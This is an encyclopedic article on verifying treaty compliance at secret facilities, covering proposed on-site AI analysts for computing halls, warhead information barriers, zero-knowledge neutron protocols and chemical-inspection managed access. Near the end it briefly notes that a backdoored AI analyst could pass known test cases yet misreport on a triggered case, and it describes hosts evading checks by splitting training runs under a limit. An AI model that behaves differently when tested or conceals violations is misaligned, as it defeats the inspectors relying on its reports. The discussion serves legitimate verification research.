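# Confidential Verification of Sensitive Facilities by On-Site AI Analysis

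## The conflict between inspection and secrecy, and the proposal to put an AI analyst on site

Confidential verification by on-site AI analysis is a proposed way to check whether a state or company is keeping an agreement when the evidence is inside a facility whose contents must stay secret. Sensors in the facility would send data to a secure computer on site. An AI model that both sides had accepted beforehand would analyze the data there, and only a short conclusion would leave the site. No treaty relies on such a system yet. Work so far consists of a few designs, some early prototypes, and decades of work on simpler devices with the same purpose.

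Every version involves two parties. The *host* owns the facility and the secrets in it. The *inspecting party*, which may be a rival state or an international body acting for several states, wants to know whether the host complies.

### Why hosts refuse inspection

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that inspections promised assurance but also created opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

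Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory on this dilemma. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches secret arming. A deal requires τ to reach some minimum, τ_min, below which the first state would gain by cheating. But as τ rises, inspectors usually see more of everything else too, which improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Above some maximum, τ_max, that state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by honouring the deal. Agreement is therefore possible only if τ_min is no greater than τ_max. If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, some level of monitoring would make a deal possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

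How much inspectors see depends on what else is kept secret at the site. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs would send inspectors to a few large reactors and enrichment plants, whereas a ban on turning that material into weapons could send them to many military bases. In one of their historical cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In another, Britain between the world wars resisted inspection for fear of showing how weak its forces were. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of guilt, though the inspecting party can seldom safely ignore it.

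Some of this exposure cannot be avoided. If an agreement requires a state to reveal where its bases are, the list of bases is also a list of targets. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes this from the extra information that inspectors pick up incidentally, even from the dust on their shoes. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which each government quietly tolerated in the other's teams. Better instruments can reduce the extra information only under what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the equipment must collect no more than the parties agreed and the host must be able to verify this.

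### An example: the computing hall

In a hypothetical case, a military site has a large hall of AI chips, which the host has declared to the inspecting state. The hall also runs secret weapons simulations. An agreement forbids AI training runs above a set size, measured in arithmetic operations. Each week the inspecting state receives one of three answers about the hall: *consistent*, *not consistent* or *cannot tell*.

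*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the underlying task of showing that known computers are not carrying out a large training run. In one approach it describes, the host keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspecting party checks that the register is accurate, and the host then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a violation.

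In this hall the register would list the weapons simulations. An inspector who checked it by ordinary means might want the number of chips, their wiring, their hours of use, their network traffic and the programs themselves. Daley observes that a rival could learn from such material how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities serve national security. The inspector could stay outside and measure something harmless, such as electricity consumption, but Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to classify a chip's work from such measurements when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive.

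Suppose the hall has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the limit on a training run is 10²⁶ operations. At full capacity, the hall performs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations a week. It would take about 41 weeks to reach the limit, so no single week's data could show that the hall alone had exceeded it. The checker must therefore keep a running total from week to week, which complicates any promise to delete everything.

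### The system from end to end

The parties begin with the *compliance question*, the exact question that the system may answer. For the hall, it might be whether the hall has put more than 10²⁶ operations into any one AI training run since the agreement took effect. The host also declares what it has and what it does, so that there is a definite claim to test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) places this step before any verification. The parties must then agree on the AI model, its written instructions and the permitted answers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives a civilian template for this. In it, a regulator and a business choose a model together, fix a prompt asking whether the business stores customers' data dangerously, and build both into a system that can output only "yes" or "no".

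The sensors in the hall could be power meters, cameras to detect chips being moved, and taps on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips and records a digital fingerprint of it. A fingerprint handed over early is called a *commitment*. It reveals nothing about the data, but if the host later alters the data, the fingerprint will no longer match.

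The readings go to the *secure server*, a computer on the host's site. The usual plan is to run the analysis in a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware would also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running.

On that server, the *AI analyst* compares the readings with the host's declaration and searches the logs and program code for anything that does not fit. A fixed program could add up chip-hours, but it would struggle to decide whether a job labelled "fluid dynamics" is really a training run, because the evidence is untidy and the host may have arranged it to mislead. Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit, since they work best on statements that can be written as precise mathematics. These limits are the main reason for putting an AI model on site.

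Only the *report* leaves, and a simple filter outside the model blocks everything except the three permitted words. The server then deletes the raw data. In the hall, the server would have to keep the running total, and probably the commitments, in case somebody later disputes a finding. Shumailov and colleagues require the model to retain nothing between uses, so these records would have to be stored outside the model, in a form both sides had approved.

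*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a small prototype of much of this chain. An AI auditor inspects a private collection of files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner of the files caps the number of questions, for instance at 40, and the auditor keeps no memory between sessions. Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret, and asked, among other things, whether each codebase implemented its paper. Audits took about 20 to 85 minutes. Most answers were positive, as expected, and the exceptions looked justified when a person read them. When Rowstron substituted a randomly chosen wrong paper, the auditor answered in every case that the code did not implement it.

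The result is good evidence that a model can reach sensible conclusions through such a narrow channel, but weaker evidence about secrecy. Rowstron emulated the isolated environment in software and sent the material to a commercial model running elsewhere, which no weapons laboratory would allow. The programmers whose code he used also hadn't been trying to fool an auditor.

### Where the idea comes from

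These designs are based on *structured transparency*, which means arranging a flow of information so that it reveals only agreed facts. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) set out a vocabulary for the idea. Its everyday examples include the secret ballot and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a suitcase without revealing what the owner packed.

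Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. First, anyone who receives a copy of some information can use it as they like. Second, information comes in bundles, so a driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her address. Third, if a neutral third party is given the bundle instead, that party knows everything in it, and someone must oversee it too. Trask and colleagues call this third problem the recursive oversight problem, and it explains much of why an AI analyst that forgets what it has seen appeals more than a human inspector, who cannot forget.

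They divide the task into five parts and illustrate each with a letter:

| Part | Meaning | In a letter | In the computing hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process the information without seeing it | The envelope | The inspecting state never sees the sensor data |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the inputs | The writer leaves sensitive details out | A year of weekly words does not give away the simulation schedule |
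| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | The readings come unaltered from the agreed sensors |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how somebody processed it | The wax seal | The agreed model, with the agreed instructions, chose the word |
| Flow governance | The parties control who may change the arrangement | A safe with a combination lock | Neither state alone can change the question |

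Withholding details to protect privacy makes the remaining information harder to verify. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a teaching text from a non-profit that develops privacy software, again uses the example of a driving licence. A police officer needs to know only that the driver may drive, but he could not check a card that bore the single word "yes". He trusts the licence because of all the other details on it. The weekly word from the computing hall also lacks such details, so the sensors, the attestation and the commitments have to make it credible.

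Trask and colleagues credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, who gave AI the central role in his 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia*. He proposed that AI systems inside a security boundary should have access to rich sources of information and follow any clue they find, but report only specific findings through filtered channels. Further controls would include a budget of queries, limits on what investigators may ask, time windows for access, and permissions that several parties must unlock together. Drexler's most detailed example is detecting domestic bomb plots without mass surveillance, but he extends the argument to hostile states and notes that the superpowers had already accepted overflights with restricted cameras and site visits limited in frequency. The essay is a sketch that identifies complexity, reliability and trust as challenges and does not claim to have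 met them.

In a 2026 variant of the design, the two parties jointly contract the AI auditor. The auditor may ask for records that seem important and missing, and its report also covers how good its access was and whether it encountered attempts to distort its conclusions. Both parties receive the report, and the host's data are then deleted from the server. For the computing hall, the report would show whether a verdict of "consistent" was based on complete records or on whatever the host chose to supply. The host would have to consent to releasing more than the one-word verdict.

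### What the system has to achieve

Research on nuclear warheads supplies the standard tests. There the inspecting party wants to know whether an object is a real warhead or a hoax, and *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) asks of any method that it accept real ones, reject hoaxes and not reveal secrets. Carried over to the hall, the tests are these:

- *Soundness*: a host that breaks the agreement is unlikely to receive a clean report. The probability of "consistent", given a violation, is low.
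- *Completeness*: a host that keeps the agreement is likely to receive a clean report. The probability of "consistent", given compliance, is high.
- *Confidentiality*: the inspecting party learns the answer to the compliance question and as little else as possible. For warheads, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) sets the ideal at nothing beyond "genuine" or "hoax".

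Any one of these requirements is easy to meet if the others do not matter. A box that printed "consistent" every week would be perfectly complete and confidential, but useless because it would never detect a violation. Adding sensors and logs makes a violation harder to hide, but it also puts more of the host's secrets on the server. Allowing "cannot tell" as an answer lets the analyst avoid guessing when a week's evidence is unclear. However, a cheating host could break a sensor to get that answer, which may serve it nearly as well as a clean report.

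The equipment creates its own conflict, between authentication and certification. *Authentication* assures the inspecting party that the equipment measures and reports truthfully, while *certification* assures the host that it is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that certification can undermine authentication, because the host may need to open the device to certify it, perhaps with no inspector present, and would then have a good opportunity to tamper with it.

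New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, shows what the two sides could accept. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination while the inspectors watched, and kept it in its own storage between visits. These rules applied to simple neutron counters, used mainly to confirm that certain objects were *not* nuclear. A server running a large AI model has far more places to hide a change. If the inspecting party takes the server away afterwards to check it for tampering, it takes a machine that has held the host's secrets. Each side has reason to want to be the last to handle the equipment, and Vavrek and colleagues still describe authentication as an open problem in arms control.

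## Warhead measurements that show only a pass or a fail

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this conflict since the late 1980s, in a narrower setting than the computing hall. US–Russian treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers but never established that the warheads on them were real. A treaty requiring states to dismantle warheads would need a way to check that each one is real, because a state could otherwise hand in dummies and keep the weapons.

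The obvious way to check a warhead is to measure its radiation. The plutonium and uranium inside emit gamma rays, and the number of rays at each energy, called the *spectrum*, depends on which isotopes (variants of an element that differ in atomic weight) the warhead contains, how much of each, and in what shape. But the spectrum would also help a rival work out the warhead's design. Disclosing such information may also be illegal. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes a widespread view that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits it.

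An *information barrier* is hardware and software that takes the secret measurement and displays only a simple result, usually a green or a red light. *Information Barriers* (2000), an American technical summary, describes it as a series of nested shells around the classified data. Inspectors would find it hard to trust a box that never opened, so the design has an open mode in which they can look inside. An electronic circuit monitors the mode and ensures that no classified data are present when the doors open.

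### Attributes and templates

The barrier needs a rule for converting a spectrum into a pass or fail light. Under the *attribute* method, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, and the device tests for each. It might check that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that its mass exceeds a set minimum. The device needs no secret data in advance, and inspectors can test it on unclassified material.

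The weakness is that the host knows the thresholds. It therefore knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected, as *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out. Suppose the minimum is two kilograms of plutonium and the real warhead holds four. The host could remove nearly half and still pass, or present a crude lump that was never part of a weapon. Tighter thresholds would exclude more fakes, but a threshold that closely describes a real warhead may itself be secret.

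The *template* method compares the object with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. It can distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing material. Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that it can also work with simpler detectors and finish in minutes, while an attribute measurement may take hours.

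The comparison is then useful only if the reference item is a real warhead. Inspectors would usually be expected to pick a missile at random from those on active duty and take a warhead from it, since a state is unlikely to arm its deterrent with dummies. The other difficulty is that the device has to store a measurement of the reference item. Glaser et al. show how little data this takes by reducing the spectrum of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, measured in August 2017, to twelve numbers. For a real warhead, such numbers would be highly sensitive.

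### What governments built

The most ambitious official project was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran from 1996 to 2002. It aimed to create what the IAEA (2001) called a "new IAEA verification system for weapon-origin material" released from the two countries' defence programmes. The agency's inspectors come from many countries, including some without nuclear weapons, so they could not see classified measurements.

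The three parties chose the attribute method. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a review by a Vienna research centre, lists three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. A gamma-ray detector would measure the composition, and a neutron counter would help establish the mass. The initiative also produced a draft legal agreement, but political support faded in both capitals and no inspections followed. Work on the device continued. Smith's *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography of the project, records that the United States paid for the final system and that VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory, built it. The laboratory demonstrated the prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

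The United States showed a system of its own to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the system tested a real weapon component, a *pit*, which is the plutonium core of a warhead, for six attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, mass, age and symmetry, and the absence of oxide. It confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing classified information. According to a second paper, *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russians chose a sample for the Americans to measure again, to show that the answers were consistent. The Americans also demonstrated a "security watchdog", which shut the system down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and then invited the visitors to examine the equipment up close.

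MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues (2000), in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*, had set two aims for the event. They wanted to show that the device could protect secrets and to convince the Russians that an inspecting party would be able to authenticate such a device. The Americans had built everything, so they could satisfy themselves on secrecy, but authentication was harder to show in an afternoon. Alexander Glaser of Princeton, in an account carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, recalls that Russian inspectors who visited in the early 2000s saw only a green light. One of them remarked that the test had proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. The story is second-hand, but the complaint is fair, because an inspector learns nothing from a pass if he has no independent reason to trust the device.

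The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first barrier project to pair a nuclear-armed state with one that had no nuclear weapons. The two countries swapped roles in the exercises, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported testing two jointly designed prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. Kütt and Glaser describe an early device that detected cobalt-60, a harmless stand-in for weapon material in this setting, and a later one designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The partners published the circuit diagrams and software, and were still working on the barrier in 2015.

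Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of research had produced no viable system. No device had met both of their conditions at once. The host must be willing to let the device measure a classified object, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which might require access to the equipment afterwards.

### The hidden switch

If the host builds the device, the inspector has to worry about a *hidden switch*, a feature that makes the device show a pass whenever the host wants one. The trigger could be a radio signal, a date, or an odd pattern in the radiation. If the inspector builds it, the host has to worry about a concealed recorder or transmitter. Building it jointly helps with the design, but the host normally still keeps the finished device before use.

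Random selection among copies reduces the problem. If the two sides produce ten identical devices, the inspectors can choose one by lot to measure the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has doctored one copy, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors will use it and a nine in ten chance that they will take the evidence home. Doctoring all ten would guarantee that the inspectors use a doctored device, but they would almost certainly discover the alteration, provided they can recognise it. The host can also draw copies by lot to check for leaks. But the inspectors still can't take home the device that measured the warhead.

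Alterations to an information barrier can be hard to recognise. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that barriers are likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Testing the device's behaviour may not reveal a hidden switch either, because the switch stays off until it is triggered. Vavrek and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. They also cite the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers compete to hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code, and which has used warhead verification as a theme.

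### Electronics simple enough to check

Kütt and Glaser responded by using a processor from the 1970s. Their prototype barrier runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt says that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit". It is also hard to believe that a manufacturer in the 1970s planted a flaw in the chip to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined.

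The prototype uses the template method. An ordinary sodium-iodide detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at the expected rate, and the computer sorts them into twelve broad energy bins. It then compares the count in each bin, *M*ᵢ, with the count in the template, *T*ᵢ, by calculating

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

The result is small if the two spectra match and grows quickly if they don't. The two sides would negotiate the cut-off in advance, allowing for differences in age and manufacture between genuine warheads. In the trial, the reference item was a cobalt-60 source, and the false item was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. The program is about 4,000 bytes.

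A very primitive computer is therefore good enough for the physics, but it is less clear whether it would satisfy two suspicious governments. Kütt and Glaser had not yet developed a method for confirming that a given 6502 processor matches the known design. The prototype also needed two purpose-built cards, one with a commercial high-voltage module and the other with a modern converter chip, and these would need checking too. The template still has to be stored somewhere, and they suggest punched cards.

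Kowitt and colleagues have since built a device without a processor. The 2026 device consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, most of them large enough to handle and cheap enough to destroy in testing. It fires a pulse of neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive within agreed windows of time. Slower neutrons arrive later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so a window can be set to respond to a chosen isotope. A row of LEDs displays the count in binary. The raw signal exists in only 15 of the components, so the host knows where to look for leaks. The device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which represented a genuine warhead, from plates of depleted uranium, which represented a hoax.

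Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a doctored component during manufacture or shipping. They also have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply, cables or neutron source, so a host that cannot corrupt the counter might try to corrupt its inputs instead.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Glaser, a physicist, and his co-authors Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, and Robert Goldston, a fusion physicist, looked for a way to avoid recording the secret at all, because the barrier causes so much trouble. They borrowed the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed such proofs for mathematical statements, including statements about what a computer has done.

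Their 2012 paper illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, she puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets to begin with, so he can't work out how many came from the bags.

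*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three, replaces the marbles with neutrons and gives the version that later experiments used. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto a grid of detectors, or pixels. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the grid would normally record an image of it, like an X-ray. But before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector a *preload*, an initial exposure to enough neutrons to cancel out the image.

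Suppose the two sides agree that every pixel should finish at 1,000 counts. If neutrons passing through the reference warhead would add 300 counts to one pixel and 550 to another, the host preloads the first with 700 and the second with 450. A warhead that matches the reference then brings every pixel to about 1,000, so the image is blank.

The counts still vary a little because neutrons arrive at random. The preload and the measurement each follow a Poisson distribution, and so does their sum. The standard deviation of the sum is the square root of its expected count, here √1,000, or about 32. An inspector learns nothing from a blank image because he could have generated such numbers himself by drawing from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1,000.

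Suppose the host presents a false item that gives 340 counts in the first pixel. The total is 1,040, which is 40 too many, or 1.3 standard deviations. A genuine item would score that high about one time in ten, so one pixel is weak evidence. If the same excess appears in 25 pixels, the combined total is 26,000 instead of 25,000. The standard deviation of that total is √25,000, or about 158, so the excess is 6.3 standard deviations, far beyond what chance would produce. Adding the counts together would miss a false item that gave too many counts in some pixels and too few in others, because the differences would cancel. Adding the squared deviations avoids this.

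The host could try to cheat by preparing a preload to suit the false item, in this case 660 instead of 700. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last minute which preloaded detectors to use on which object, and one of the objects is the trusted reference warhead. The possible totals are these:

| | Preload of 700, made for the reference item | Preload of 660, made for the false item |
|---|---|---|
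| Reference item (300 counts) | 1,000 | 960 |
| False item (340 counts) | 1,040 | 1,000 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair each item with its own preload, which has a probability of one half. The chance of escaping detection in all five of five rounds is about 3%. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

A single round is more likely to detect cheating when it includes more objects. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, find that with *n* objects, including the reference, the host's best strategy for cheating is to make all the others false and supply preloads to match. The chance of escaping detection is then at most 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*), where β is the chance that a mismatched pair passes anyway. With ten objects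 and β at 0.1, this limit is 0.19.

Philippe and colleagues also built the system. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when a neutron hits them, so the count needs no electronics inside the detector. Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in patterns under a hood, stood in for warheads. Seven detectors recorded each pattern ten times, for a target of 1,191 bubbles apiece. The genuine pattern produced a result well within the range of chance (P = 0.47). The experiment clearly detected three of the four false patterns, which had the two sides swapped, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed. The evidence was weaker (P = 0.013) for the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. An inspector who treated that result as a failure would also reject more than 1% of genuine items.

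The experiment shows that the cancelling works, at least for simple objects viewed from one angle, but it used no nuclear material. Isotopes are also hard to tell apart with fast neutrons, so a host might substitute a cheaper material that blocks the neutrons equally well. Philippe and colleagues propose measuring at several neutron energies to detect such a substitution.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes more serious practical problems. The method proves only that the objects are alike, so if there is no trusted warhead among them, they could all be empty containers. A trusted warhead has to be present, under guard, at every inspection for as long as the treaty lasts.

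They also point out that the secret is safe only if the measurement goes as planned. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the detector in the example would read 700, and the inspector could subtract that from 1,000 to get the secret figure of 300. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave its outline in the image. Even errors too small to notice could add up over many inspections. An inspector would reasonably want to see the equipment reject a false item, but any rejection exposes part of the preload. As a partial remedy, Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the pixels before anyone sees them, which destroys the image but still shows whether any count is wrong.

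### Hiding the measurement in a metal foil

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT wanted a method that was sensitive to isotopes. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) relied on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which each isotope absorbs gamma rays at a few sharply defined energies and then re-emits them. A beam sent through a warhead therefore comes out weaker at those energies, by an amount that depends on how much of the isotope it passed through.

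The beam then hits a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of what remains and glows, and shielded detectors record the glow. In simplified form, its brightness at one energy is

*S* = *A* · e^(−μ*D*) · *f*(*X*),

where *D* is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, *X* is its thickness in the foil, μ measures how strongly it absorbs, and *A* depends on the equipment. The inspector sees *S* but knows neither *D* nor *X*, so he can't solve for *D*. He can still compare. If the same foil gives the same *S* for the reference warhead and for the one under inspection, the two contain the same amount. The inspectors measure from several angles, to catch a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape.

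Kemp and colleagues tested the idea by simulating it on a model of a Soviet warhead. MIT News' *A novel approach to a longstanding challenge in nuclear arms control* reports that a pair of simulated 21-second measurements detected a standard set of hoaxes with a probability above 99.9%. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* describes the first laboratory test, which used depleted uranium as the genuine material and lead as the fake. The three complete fakes differed from their references by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and a fake with half the uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A genuine item measured on a different day differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam had drifted. These measurements took about an hour per object. A real warhead is thicker, and a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would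 need between 15 minutes and five hours to measure it from each angle.

This method reveals more than the neutron version because the inspector sees a disguised spectrum rather than a blank. An isotope emits at several energies, each of which gives the inspector another equation, and with enough equations he might solve for *D*. The host can add further plates of unknown thickness in front of the warhead, so that any solution gives only an upper limit. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a similar disguise was feasible with neutrons. The 2026 device of Kowitt and colleagues adds its own foil to the analogue counter, combining a physical disguise with an electronic barrier so that one failure would not reveal everything.

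### From warheads to an AI analyst

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification system of each type (limits on weapons, non-proliferation and test bans), and thinks similar results are possible for AI if states first develop inspection methods that protect secrets. But those systems relied on declarations, satellites, seismographs and inspectors with fairly simple instruments. None depended on measuring a warhead behind a barrier, a method that has produced only prototypes in thirty years. The reasons are partly political rather than purely technical, since no treaty ever required such a device and the Trilateral Initiative lost its sponsors.

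The procedures carry over best. In the computing hall, the inspecting party could randomly choose which of several servers to install and which to dismantle. It could name the hours of activity for the AI analyst to examine closely only after the host had handed over its commitments. It could also mix in prepared cases with known answers, as inspectors do when they test a detector on known samples, though a model with a backdoor might behave well on those and badly on a case that contains the trigger. The host could insist on a watchdog circuit and confine the raw data to as few components as possible.

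Making everything small enough to check does not work for AI analysis. A 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and the barrier's program fits in 4,000 bytes, whereas a capable AI model has billions of numerical parameters and runs on chips with billions of transistors. Nobody can yet read those parameters as an engineer reads a circuit diagram, so inspecting every part would not show that the model's answers were honest.

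The zero-knowledge designs also depend on two warheads of the same type being nearly identical. A reference warhead can be taken off a missile, and the host can cancel out a warhead's image because it knows in advance what a match should look like. A computing hall has no such reference, and an honest week of work there may look quite unlike the week before. The AI analyst therefore has to read the actual logs and code. This puts the secrets inside the box again, and the host has to rely on an information barrier to protect them.

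AI has begun to appear in warhead verification, but in a much smaller role. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes running a neural network on measurements that stay encrypted throughout, and Kowitt and colleagues mention a Chinese design that also uses deep learning. In both, the network would only classify an object as genuine or not. Researchers can measure its error rate on thousands of simulated warheads and hoaxes. It is much harder to estimate the chance that an AI analyst will mistake a disguised training run for a fluid dynamics simulation.

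The computing hall's limit of 10²⁶ operations is an attribute with a known threshold and, as with any such threshold, a host could stay just below it. The host could split a forbidden run into several pieces, each under the limit, and a device that only added up operations would pass every one. An AI analyst might notice that one job begins with the saved results of another. But the two sides would have to let it look for forms of cheating they had not listed, and accept that neither could predict exactly what it would do with the host's data.

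## Limited disclosure in chemical, nuclear and overflight inspections

Warhead barriers never got past the prototype stage, but inspectors of chemical plants and nuclear facilities have worked for decades under limits on what they may learn. Some limits govern where inspectors can walk, some are built into the instruments, and others depend on who keeps the data.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits private chemical plants as well as military sites. Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.

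An inspected site may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for *managed access*, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see and do in each part of the site. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host may clear papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

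The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings or rooms at random. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the inspectors may enter eight. If the host is hiding banned work in one room, the inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it. If the work takes up four rooms, they have about a 61% chance of entering at least one of them. Random choice protects most of the site's secrets, but it works best against violations that need a lot of space.

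In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered or closed off has no banned purpose. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty forbids a host to use national security to hide a violation, but an inspector facing a locked door can't tell whether it protects a real secret or hides a violation.

During negotiations, the host may also delay access inside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Inspectors can watch the exits and examine departing vehicles, again under managed access, but they may not search people or their private cars. The host could remove a notebook or a memory stick in that time, but would struggle to remove a reactor vessel.

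Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Members had turned instead to improvised missions, above all in Syria. The inspectors train for challenge inspections, but many governments have neglected the practical arrangements. By May 2025, 51 members had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies a team could use.

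### A chemical analyser that displays only matches

Many routine inspections take place at plants that handle "Schedule 2" chemicals, which have legitimate industrial uses but could also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. Since September 2006, inspectors have taken samples at some of these plants to check for listed chemicals that the owner has not declared. A full analysis could also reveal a company's solvents, by-products and recipes.

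The inspectors' main instrument combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the compounds in a sample by how long each takes to pass through a narrow tube. The spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and records their masses, which form a pattern characteristic of the compound. In "open" mode, the chemist can see all the patterns and look them up in commercial libraries of ordinary chemicals. In "blinded" mode, software compares the patterns only with the OPCW's own database and displays only the matches.

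According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, the software separates compounds whose signals overlap, scores each against the database, and treats a score above 80% as an identification. The instrument can detect a listed chemical at 1 to 10 parts per million but cannot measure its quantity. The inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. Two are for analysis on site, and four are reserved for outside laboratories in case the result is unclear. The host keeps one, and the host and inspectors hold the last jointly. Under American law, samples from US plants may not leave the country.

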